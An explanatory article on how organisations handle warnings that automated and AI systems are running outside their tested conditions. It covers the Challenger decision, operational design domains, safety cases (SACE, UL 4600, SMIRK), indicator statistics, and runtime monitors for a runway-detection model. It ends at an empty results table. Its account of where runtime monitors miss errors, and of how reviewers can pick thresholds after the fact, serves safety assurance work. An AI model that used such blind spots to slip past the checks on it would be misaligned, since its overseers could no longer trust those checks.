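# How Institutions Review Warnings That an AI System Is Operating Outside Its Tested Conditions

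## Tested conditions, boundary warnings and who reviews them

Engineers test an AI system under a limited range of conditions, such as certain roads, certain patients or certain kinds of input. Once in use, it may operate outside that range. A boundary warning is any signal, from a machine or a person, that a system is at or beyond the edge of the conditions its designers intended or its tests covered. It might be a message on a dashboard, a nurse's complaint or a cluster of similar accidents. Whether the warning has any effect depends on who in the surrounding institution hears of it, who may stop the system, and who can change the terms on which it runs.

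The problem is older than AI. Public hearings documented one instance of it, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, almost hour by hour.

### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings failed to seal the gap between segments. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, that was 15°F colder than at any previous launch.

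Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had heard the forecast the afternoon before. Rubber hardens in the cold and takes longer to fill a gap. After a flight in January 1985, they had found soot that had blown past the first of the two seals in a joint. They calculated that the O-rings on that flight had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest for any launch. "We were way below our data base," one of the engineers, Robert Ebeling, later told the commission's staff. That evening, on a conference call with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F.

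The engineers' evidence was thin. Someone on the call pointed out that another flight had shown soot at 75°F, and when managers asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company returned to the call and recommended launching.

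Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider. Lund said the question had changed without his noticing. At every earlier review Thiokol had needed to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night it was trying to show that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified, and nobody could have. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, remarked to Boisjoly that five of the seals did not fail even on Challenger, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

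The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought the Challenger launch was a case of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind when archival documents showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. She called the failure the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat as normal something they once regarded as an anomaly. Damage to the seals was at first a departure from the design, but the shuttle kept returning, and NASA compared each new flight with the ones it had already accepted. The commission had described much the same progression, in which managers first failed to recognize the problem and then treated it as an acceptable risk, so the two accounts differ more over blame than over the sequence of events.

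In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of tolerating foam debris that struck the vehicle at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported "echoes" of Challenger. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the board's report, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) acknowledges, so it is not an independent test of her theory. But Sally Ride, the board member who remarked on the echoes, had also sat on the Challenger commission.

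### The operational design domain and the tested envelope

Companies that build automated vehicles write down the conditions in which their vehicles are meant to drive, called the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, defines the ODD in J3016, its vocabulary of driving automation, as the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and features that the road must have or lack. One example in J3016 is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions must hold at once, so the same vehicle on the same base at midnight is outside its ODD. The term has spread to ships, trains and farm robots, and it also works for software that doesn't control a moving machine. The ODD of a diagnostic program, for example, would name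 the patients and the kinds of scan it is for.

The boundary of an ODD is less sharp than the definition suggests. Suppose a highway system requires clearly visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. According to SAE International, the system may continue for a while by other means, such as a digital map or the car in front, and call on the driver only if the lines stay hidden for longer. The automation therefore determines when a lapse in conditions calls for a fallback. The manufacturer decides where the boundary lies, and SAE International acknowledges in a footnote that this choice may reflect business considerations, such as revenue potential, that are unrelated to what the technology can do.

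An ODD states the conditions in which a system is intended to operate. The tested envelope is the range of conditions for which somebody has test evidence that the system is safe, and the two don't have to match. If a city approves a delivery robot for use in rain but the maker has tested it only in drizzle, a robot in a cloudburst is inside its ODD and outside its tested envelope. Software that compares the weather with the ODD will raise no warning, because rain is permitted, although nobody knows whether the cameras will work or the wheels will grip in rain that heavy. Conversely, if the maker tested the robot thoroughly at night but the city allows deliveries only by day, a robot out after dark has left its ODD but is still in well-tested conditions, and is probably safer than the one in the cloudburst.

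Challenger launched at 36°F, which was within the approved temperature range but far outside past experience. Charles Stevenson, who led the team that inspected the launch pad for ice, told the commission at a hearing on February 27, 1986, that the written launch rules allowed temperatures from 31 to 99°F. The rules set no temperature limit for the boosters.

People can disagree about where the tested envelope ends. On the night before the launch, NASA managers believed that Thiokol had qualified the booster motor for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy took the 40 degrees to mean the average temperature of the propellant, which stood at 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, objected that so much propellant would barely cool during hours of extreme cold, so its average temperature gave no assurance about the seals. Mulloy also had two tests in which an O-ring had sealed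 at 30°F, but they used a laboratory rig rather than a real joint. The coldest test he knew of that included both the O-ring and its protective putty was at 40°F, and technicians had smoothed the putty beforehand. Depending on which evidence one counted, the envelope ended at 30, 40 or 53 degrees. Developers face the same question when they test an AI system in simulation or on cleaned-up data and must decide how much of the real world those tests cover.

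### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Its claims are what the developer wants others to accept, such as that a delivery robot will not injure pedestrians on a particular city's pavements. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and it is easy to leave out because a large volume of test results can look like proof. The assumptions are what the developer takes for granted in that reasoning, such as that rain in service will be no heavier than rain in the tests.

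Boundary warnings usually call into question the assumptions behind a safety case. After the cloudburst, the claim that the robot is safe may still be true, but it has lost part of its support, and anyone who still relies on it is relying on something the developer has not shown. A reviewer needs a written list of the safety case's assumptions to find the one that failed and trace which claims depended on it.

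Under guidance from the University of York, the developer of an autonomous vehicle should demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either on its own or by handing control to a human driver. A developer who cannot show enough safety within the defined conditions may have to restrict them further. The developer therefore has to prove in the safety case that the vehicle can produce a boundary warning and act on it. Published methods such as SACE, from the same university, and the American standard UL 4600 give developers a procedure for building the whole safety argument.

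### The path of a warning

Six steps lead from a change in conditions to a change in the rules: detection, alert, immediate containment, report, review, and revision of the operational design domain (ODD) or the safety case. A warning can be lost at any step, and the Challenger hearings include an example for each.

Detection means a sensor or a person picks up the abnormal condition. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters and read about 25°F on the left one and about 8°F near the lower end of the right one. They did not report the figures because the launch rules set no temperature limit for the boosters. An AI system has the same weakness if its developers left the relevant condition out of the ODD or gave the system no sensor to detect it. Detectors also fail by going off so often that people stop paying attention.

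An alert carries the detection to someone who can act on it in time. In a car with what SAE International calls Level 3 automation, which drives itself but expects a person to take over on demand, the alert is a request to intervene, and it is little use if that person has fallen asleep. In an organization, a warning can also fail to reach someone able to act on it. NASA arranged its launch reviews in four levels, from the contractors at Level IV up to an associate administrator at Level I. Stanley Reinartz, a Level III manager who took part in the call with Thiokol, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to escalate the matter to someone with more authority. Late that night Mulloy telephoned the Level II manager, Arnold Aldrich, about rough seas in the area where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. He thought that no launch rule required it and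 that his own level had resolved the issue.

Immediate containment limits the possible harm before anyone knows the cause. For a vehicle, this often means reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state such as being parked at the roadside. In SAE International's scheme, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to do this without human help. Stopping can itself be hazardous, for example in moving traffic. For an organization, containment is a hold on further use. After a flight on which a backup O-ring showed erosion, NASA put a constraint on all shuttle launches from July 1985. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger. Neither Aldrich nor the Level I administrator, Jesse Moore, knew of the constraint or the waivers. A hold offers very little protection if one manager can lift it without telling anyone above him.

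A report records an event for people who were not there. NASA required each project to log anomalies from every flight and submit them to Level II for formal closure. When Aldrich reviewed those files after the accident, he found that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log and no series of reports connected the damage from one flight to the next. Companies running AI systems must also choose which events to record, and a company that records only collisions will have no reports of near misses to examine.

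Review begins when somebody with the authority to restrict the system weighs what the warning means. The outcome depends heavily on the burden of proof, as Lund discovered. Data are scarce by definition outside the tested envelope, so a reviewer who demands proof of danger before restricting anything will nearly always let the system continue, and will feel justified by the lack of evidence. Under the reverse rule, the system stops until someone shows that operating it is safe, so the same lack of evidence becomes a reason to wait. The drawback is that this rule also halts many operations that would have gone well. Thiokol and NASA were both used to working under it, but they abandoned it the night before the Challenger launch.

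The last step is to change the ODD, the safety case or both. The institution might restrict the system's scope to fewer conditions or run new tests that extend the envelope. It might also fix the system and make a new case for its safety. Thiokol in effect recommended a scope restriction, with a new minimum of 53°F. Mulloy objected to creating a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and feared that it might ground the shuttle until April. His objection to making rules overnight had some merit, but Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would have expected such a limit to be in the launch rules and that, with this information, he would not have launched below it.

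Changes can also be incomplete. A company may narrow the ODD but leave the failed assumption in its safety case, where it could be used to justify the next expansion. The safety argument may also shift without anyone deciding to change it. This happens in the normalization of deviance, when a standard loosens and nobody writes the change down.

### Sources of warnings and levels of review

A runtime monitor watches the system during use and raises a warning when something looks abnormal in the surroundings, the incoming data or the model's output. It can react in a fraction of a second, but only to the kinds of abnormality its designers thought of. Challenger had no such monitor for its seals. According to Columbia Magazine, engineers got no readings of the seals' condition in flight and had to wait until the hardware came back.

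People who use or maintain a system notice things that no sensor was built to detect, but they have trouble getting others to believe them. Boisjoly had handled the sooty joints and was sure that cold made them worse, but he had only photographs and his judgment, and his listeners wanted numbers. Fleet and incident data can provide numbers, because an event that looks like bad luck in one vehicle or hospital may turn out to be common across hundreds. This takes time, because the events have to happen and someone has to log them in a form that allows comparison before any pattern appears.

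The company or agency that operates the system nearly always reviews a warning first. It has the most information and can act fastest, but it also pays for every hour of stoppage. All four of NASA's review levels sat inside the organization that wanted to launch or inside its contractor, and the presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. The commission also found that Marshall tended to settle serious problems internally instead of passing them on. An outside reviewer, such as an independent assessor or a research group, has less at stake, but it usually depends on the operator for access and can criticize a decision but not stop it. Regulators and official investigators may have the legal power to demand documents, restrict a system or withdraw its approval, but they tend to get involved late, as the commission did.

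Reviewers outside the company also depend on what was recorded in earlier steps. The complete readiness file for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick, but none of its documents mentioned the O-ring problem.

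## Safety-case methods for operation outside tested conditions: SACE and UL 4600

Once a system leaves the environment stated in its safety case, the argument no longer applies. The engineer Philip Koopman pointed out in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) that the usual definition of a safety case doesn't settle who or what should deal with the departure. Two published methods address this problem. Developers who follow the University of York's SACE guidance plan before launch what the system will do outside its operational design domain (ODD). Companies that follow the UL 4600 standard keep measuring after launch whether the claims in their safety case hold.

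### SACE: leaving the ODD and returning

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) splits the claim that a system is safe into one claim that it is safe inside its defined operating context and another that it stays safe outside it. The seventh of SACE's eight stages deals with operation outside that context.

Developers first work out how the system could end up outside its ODD while still running on its own. Conditions may change without warning, as when a car meets a flash flood. The system may miss the boundary or detect it too late. The boundary may also be vague. For example, a farm robot approved for rain but not for snow has no obvious point at which to stop when cold rain turns to sleet and then to snow. Even if the system recognizes the boundary, nobody may be able to take over, or the system may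 hand over control too slowly.

The developers then describe the conditions outside and look for hazards in them. For example, if a storm carries a drone out to sea and the drone loses contact with its base, landing at once may be the wrong response. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine.

Next, the developers must show that the system can recognize the boundary, which it often cannot measure directly. A car with a rainfall limit in its ODD might rely on the sensor that controls its wipers and treat the switch to their fastest setting as the limit, provided that the switch happens before the rain reaches the actual limit. Developers also need margins because sensors are noisy and slow. For example, a drone that may fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its maximum. Some ODDs have gaps in the middle. If the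 training data for a tumour-detection program cover only patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, a 50-year-old is outside its ODD.

Developers check this recognition as the system approaches and crosses the boundary, both when leaving and when returning. They ask whether it could react too early or too late, misjudge its position, or rely on an outdated assessment. For example, a ship that steers itself only in wide channels could repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back on a waterway of varying width. It might keep control where the channel is too narrow, or give it up in open water when the crew isn't ready. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a system which keeps crossing the boundary should count as outside for a minimum period, and that it should err towards reporting an exit early. While a human is in control, the system should never take over outside the ODD.

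The developers also need what SACE calls a minimum risk strategy, a plan for what the system does once it is outside its tested conditions. Often the best plan is to return to those conditions. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car in extreme weather needs another way to reduce the danger. Handing control to a person is common but has well-known weaknesses. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and they lose their skills through lack of practice, yet handovers tend to happen when conditions are difficult.

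The finished argument rests on three claims: the system detects when it is leaving its ODD, its strategy keeps it safe outside the ODD, and it stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction. To support these claims, the developer justifies how the system interprets the boundary, analyses how recognition and handover could fail, and provides test results showing that the system carries out its strategy. Tests can cover only part of a complicated boundary, so simulation and further analysis may be needed for the rest. The developer must also record whose tolerance for risk the strategy reflects. For a car, engineers usually decide what risk is acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear it.

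These methods assume that the boundary people write down is the one that affects the system's performance. Ryan and McDermid doubt this in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, although McDermid co-wrote SACE. Fog and heavy rain are hard for human drivers, but an image-recognition model may cope with fog and fail on something no person would find difficult. In one of their examples, a model labelled street art on a building as a bus. They argue that testing against a human-written ODD can create false confidence, and propose probing the model to find the limits of its competence, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

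### SMIRK, a safety case with an out-of-distribution monitor

A Swedish research project ran into this mismatch, although its published account does not discuss it at length. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians. SMIRK ran only in a driving simulator, and its makers warned against using it in a real vehicle. They limited the ODD to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this narrow ODD, the safety case needed 34 documents and other pieces of evidence under AMLAS, York's companion method for machine learning.

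When SMIRK's radar found an object less than four seconds from collision, an image-recognition model checked the camera picture for a pedestrian. If the model found one, a runtime monitor checked whether the picture resembled the training data. The monitor was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, usually with larger errors when the picture differs from its training data. If the monitor rejected the picture, SMIRK did not brake. Borg and colleagues chose this response because they worried about ghost braking, in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't a person. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but has almost no chance of counteracting a sudden unnecessary stop.

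Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on human figures and objects that the developers had held back. Within 80 metres, the model alone produced 330 false detections in 158,066 images, about twice the permitted rate. The monitor cut them to 23, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, misses rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2% of images. This was still below the 7% limit, so SMIRK passed.

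SMIRK met the 7% limit on average, but the paper's breakdown by type of pedestrian suggests that it exceeded the limit for one type. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved the only adult male in the test set, a construction worker. The training data contained three human figures, none of them a construction worker. All the extra misses happened within 50 metres, where the worker appeared in roughly a third of the images, so SMIRK missed him in about 8% of the images that showed him at that range. The ODD that the developers had written included construction workers, but the monitor often treated this one as unfamiliar. SMIRK still braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios that the team ran through the whole system, four of which featured the worker.

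The monitor was also so unreliable for objects less than 10 metres away that the developers switched it off at that range. An early version examined the whole camera picture and showed promise at noticing nightfall or heavy fog, either of which would have put the car outside its ODD. But that version could not tell a cone or a box from a person, because the object made up too little of the picture. The developers therefore had the monitor examine only the area around the detected object, which made it suitable for catching strange objects but poor at detecting changes in the surroundings.

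Companies in the project were also highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what. An outsider can inspect SMIRK's code, data and argument, but would struggle to find out who was responsible for a particular decision.

### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

SACE covers only the work done before deployment, so a developer could follow every step and never learn that a safety claim had proved false on the road. UL 4600 extends the safety case into daily operation. Its latest edition, the third, came out in March 2023 and added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A proposed US law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of automated commercial trucks to establish a safety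 case, and UL Standards & Engagement is promoting UL 4600 as a way to do so.

The standard's main tool for checking a safety case in use is the safety performance indicator, or SPI. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody needs to repair the argument. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses is not an SPI by itself, because the acceptable share depends on how well the other sensors can compensate. A measure of how smoothly the car corners may be useful to the company, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

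Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that companies can't satisfy UL 4600 by counting crashes alone. Crashes are a lagging indicator, meaning they reveal a problem after the harm has occurred. Companies also need leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which may give them time to act.

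Because each SPI belongs to a claim, reviewers know where in the argument to start when an SPI is breached. In the process that Ratiu and colleagues derive from the standard, staff look for the root cause, reassess the risk and choose a response. They may revise the safety case, add better indicators, or change the software or its training data. They may also restrict operations by lowering speeds, excluding certain areas or, in the extreme, grounding the fleet. How quickly they must act depends on how much the risk has risen and on the size of the fleet, since a large fleet runs into the same problem more often.

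A claim can also be false without any breach, because the indicator may not catch every way the claim can fail. When the claim is about a rate, even a breach needs interpretation. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows for one incident of a given type per 100 million km. When one happens, it might be the incident the safety case allowed for or the start of a trend, and only fleet-wide records can help determine which.

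### Four ODD exits in a million miles

Suppose a safety case claims that a fleet will make at most one unplanned ODD exit per million miles on average, and four occur in the first million. If exits happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an average of λ exits per million miles, the probability of exactly k exits is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. For an average of one, the probability of three or fewer is

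e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.981

That leaves about 1.9% for four or more. If the true average were below one, the figure would be lower still.

A review board may conclude that the claim fits the data poorly and that the company should stop relying on it until someone has investigated. The best estimate of the rate is now four per million miles, but because it rests on only four events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 10.2. The board should also check what else depended on the claim. If the safety case assumed that one exit in 100 leads to a crash, the expected number of such crashes rises from one per 100 million miles to four.

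The 1.9% measures how surprising the data would be if the claim were true, so the board cannot conclude that the claim has a 1.9% chance of being true. That probability also depends on what the board had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose its members were 90% sure that the rate was one per million and thought that, if it wasn't, it was four per million. After seeing exactly four exits, they should give the claim a probability of about 41%. That is a steep fall from 90%, and probably enough to justify a restriction.

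The board also cannot tell from the count what caused the exits or whether the vehicles are dangerous, since all four may have stopped harmlessly at the roadside. If a single cloudburst caused all four exits, they were not independent and the 1.9% no longer applies, but the board might worry more about vehicles failing together than about random failures.

A count below the threshold is only weak evidence that the exit rate is as low as the company claimed. If the true rate were two exits per million miles, double the claimed rate, the fleet would have only about a 14% chance of reaching four exits in its first million miles.

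The test also works only if the company fixed the threshold, and the stretch of driving it applies to, before anyone saw the results. Managers who choose the threshold after four exits can set it at five and report no problem. They can also keep driving until the average returns to one per million and stop counting there. A critic can make the opposite mistake by searching the records for whatever looks worst. If a company tracks 20 independent indicators, each with a 1.9% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one goes off is about 32% even when every claim is true. Picking out that indicator afterwards and quoting the 1.9% greatly overstates the evidence.

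A board that notices a worrying pattern only in hindsight can restrict the fleet as a precaution, write down a threshold, and test whether the pattern holds on new miles. However, miles driven under the restriction provide evidence only about the narrower operational design domain (ODD).

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because escaped fuel had reached a hot-air duct, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier, but had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that competent work on the safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. The people involved had treated the safety case as documentation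 because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for some 30 years was safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety-case format itself encourages bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. Her proposal is compatible with the burden of proof that NASA and Thiokol abandoned the night before the Challenger launch. Analysts can search for danger as hard as possible while managers refuse to operate the system until someone has shown that it is safe.

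Defenders of safety cases have taken up part of her advice by writing counter-arguments into the case. Ratiu and colleagues do this for the argument for SPIs. They list 11 ways in which it might fail, including that no set of indicators can cover an open world and that the company may respond too late. They then propose indicators that would reveal such failures. If a crash occurs and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the set is incomplete. If new breaches of the same indicator arrive before staff have finished analysing the old ones, the review process has fallen behind and the company needs to take immediate precautions. If breaches continue after a restriction, the restriction was too weak. This improves on a document that lists only reasons for confidence, but the proposal was untested in 2024, and a team that wants a favourable answer can write weak objections to its own case.

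Independent challenge is meant to deal with that. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA proposed to the British government that manufacturers and operators of low-speed automated vehicles each submit a safety case report to a regulator. They would have to name the specific routes, and a company that had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes. The regulator would see a report rather than the full safety case, which HORIBA MIRA thought might be too large to scrutinize, so the company would still decide much of what the regulator read. An independent adviser can also fail in its role, as Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ had on the Nimrod project.

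Live indicators are harder to dispute, because exits and crashes happen whether or not the company's analysts are looking for them. HORIBA MIRA wanted monitoring in service to check the assumptions behind each safety case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) made a similar demand after an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case. But the company normally chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold, and those choices can also introduce bias. Having an outside reviewer approve the thresholds before launch would reduce that freedom.

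### Updating the safety case after a warning

It is easier to find out whether a company has adopted a standard than whether a warning has ever changed its safety case. Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks for Walmart and other companies, uses UL 4600 as the foundation of its safety case, according to UL Standards & Engagement. Its use of the standard doesn't show what Gatik does after a breach.

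*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how developers put principles such as safety and accountability into practice in working machine-learning systems. The review found many tools that detect or document problems, but they rarely connected warnings from a running system to development records and accountable people in a way that ensured follow-up. Many of the studies described prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic use. Because the review covers machine-learning operations in general, it gives only indirect reason to suspect that safety cases go stale, and it doesn't measure how often they do.

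*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists practical obstacles to a continually updated safety case, including an overload of operating data, the computing needed to revise an argument automatically when the AI's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards and tools. These obstacles make the ideal in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) look demanding. That paper proposes a life cycle for the safety arguments of automated vehicles, in which the argument should never be invalid after deployment and SPI breaches should prompt updates before the risk becomes unreasonable. Under UL 4600, though, a breach means that a claim has already failed. A company could meet the ideal only if its SPIs were attached to lower-level claims and it had enough other protection for the main claim to hold while staff made repairs.

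Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, try to automate part of the update. Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before launch, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method turns such counts into three numbers that add up to one: belief that the claim holds, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, belief is r / (r + s + 2), or about 95.6% here. If new results are simply added to old ones, a long good record outweighs recent failures. Ten more missed cones in a row would lower belief only to about 95.2%.

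Herd and colleagues therefore group new observations into short windows. A window without breaches raises confidence gradually, while breaches shift belief to disbelief at once. This departs from standard Bayesian statistics, but they prefer a quick response to an exact probability. They demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, where the software could compare its detections with the true positions of the cones. On a real road, the software doesn't have those true positions, so a company would need another way to discover that it had missed a cone. The method changes only the confidence attached to a claim, so somebody with authority over the fleet must still decide how low that confidence may fall before the vehicles stop driving through roadworks.

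## A runway-detection system with three kinds of monitor

A driving simulator can identify the traffic cones that software missed, but an aircraft coming in to land has no correct answers to check against, so a runtime monitor has to look for indirect signs that the software may be wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sorted these signs into three kinds and built a monitor for each. An ODD monitor checks whether the operating conditions are those the designers intended. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, like the one in SMIRK, checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs of a mistake.

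Researchers often call detectors that read the model's internal values OOD monitors. Dario and colleagues count them as OMS monitors because, when one goes off, nobody can tell whether the input was strange or the model misread an ordinary one. The difference matters to reviewers because a strange input may call for a scope restriction or more training data, while a misread ordinary input means the model is failing in conditions where people had reason to trust it.

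### The landing task

The software in the experiment detects the runway in a camera image so that the aircraft can work out its position. Its written ODD requires a runway with standard markings, fully in view, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, allows a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees of deviation to either side, and limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

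The images came from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic pictures made with Google Earth Studio, and the team kept the 7,868 (64%) that fell inside the landing cone. They trained a small object-detection model, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of these images, which showed 22 runways, and tuned it on the remaining 1,458, which showed five other runways.

They then tested the model on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not been trained on. The model marks a runway by drawing a box around it. For a box to count as a match, the area it shared with the correct box had to be at least 70% of the total area the two covered, rather than the usual 50%. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match. The model got about 20% of the images wrong, which is far too many for use on an aircraft but provides plenty of errors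 for testing the monitors.

### Checking the operating conditions

The ODD monitor is a set of rules that rejects the image if any of the six values for the aircraft's position and attitude lies outside the landing cone. A real aircraft would get these values from satellite navigation and motion sensors. Engineers can read the rules and verify them one by one, which helps considerably in certification.

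The monitor can check only the conditions it has data for. The LARD dataset has no weather data, so the monitor checked only whether the aircraft was inside the cone. An aircraft descending through fog inside the cone would be outside the ODD but would not set off an alarm. An ODD monitor also does not detect model failures in permitted conditions.

### Comparing images with the training data

The OOD monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). For each property, the team fitted a curve to the values in the training images and marked the extremes, for example the outermost 1%, as unfamiliar. If any value falls in the unfamiliar range, the monitor rejects the image before the model processes it.

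This can detect fog without a weather sensor, much as Tesla's cars estimate visibility from their own camera images, but it can't identify what an image shows. A taxiway in good light could have ordinary values for all four properties, yet mistaking it for a runway would still be dangerous. Detecting a change in content requires a more complex method that can interpret the scene, and engineers then have to show that this method is reliable too.

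Checking the properties one at a time also misses odd combinations of ordinary values. A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, a score for how far an input lies from the average of the training data. It allows for how much each property normally varies and for how the properties vary together. If x is the list of measured properties, μ the list of their averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records that variation, then

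D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With only two properties, this becomes simple enough to work by hand. Let z₁ and z₂ be the brightness and the amount of edges, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose that brightness and number of edges have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, so bright images usually have many edges. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a D² of 2.5. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness but 1.5 below in edges, as a bright haze might produce, has a D² of 22.5. A monitor that checks each property separately would treat the two images as equally ordinary.

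Someone must then choose a threshold t, the score above which the alarm goes off. If the two properties follow a normal distribution, the share of ordinary images with a D² above t is e^(−t/2). Limiting false alarms to 1% of ordinary images therefore requires a threshold of −2 × ln(0.01), or about 9.2. The hazy image sets off the alarm at this threshold, and the other one does not.

Real data seldom follow a normal distribution closely. Engineers can instead use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of ordinary images held back from fitting. With n such images and an accepted false-alarm rate of ε, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold. For 999 images and a rate of 1%, that is the 990th score. A new image from the same source then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever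 distribution the data follow.

The guarantee covers only images from the same source as the calibration images, so it may not hold at a new airport. In the runway experiment, if each of the four properties had a cut-off of 1% at both ends, the monitor should have rejected at most 8% of images resembling the training set, but it rejected 19% of the ordinary test images. Some of those may have been unusual, since the test set also included approaches outside the cone, but an airline that had planned for the calibrated rate would have seen more than twice as many rejections as it expected. The calibration also doesn't measure how many strange images the monitor will catch. Engineers can estimate that only by thinking of strange images and testing the monitor on them.

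### Looking inside the model

The OMS monitor runs after the model has processed the image. Whenever the model reports a runway, the monitor checks the list of numbers in the last layer before the output. To set up the monitor, the team collected these lists for the correct detections in the training images and sorted them into groups. A method called box abstraction then records the lowest and highest value at each position in the list for each group. These ranges define a box for each group, and the monitor rejects a new detection if its list falls outside all the boxes.

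Because the boxes contain only correct detections, this monitor targets errors directly. It can accept an unusual image that the model handles well and reject an ordinary one that the model misreads. But it examines detections, so it has little to check when the model misses the runway entirely. It also depends on the internal values of the model it is checking, so whatever disrupts the model may also disrupt the monitor.

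One simpler OMS monitor rejects any detection with a low confidence score, although models often give very high scores to wrong outputs. Another checks for inconsistency over time, such as a runway that disappears for a frame and comes back.

### What the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues measured the errors each monitor caught (the safety gain), the errors it missed (the residual hazard) and the correct predictions it rejected (the availability cost), each as a share of the whole test set. The last column below can be calculated from the other figures.

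| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct predictions rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
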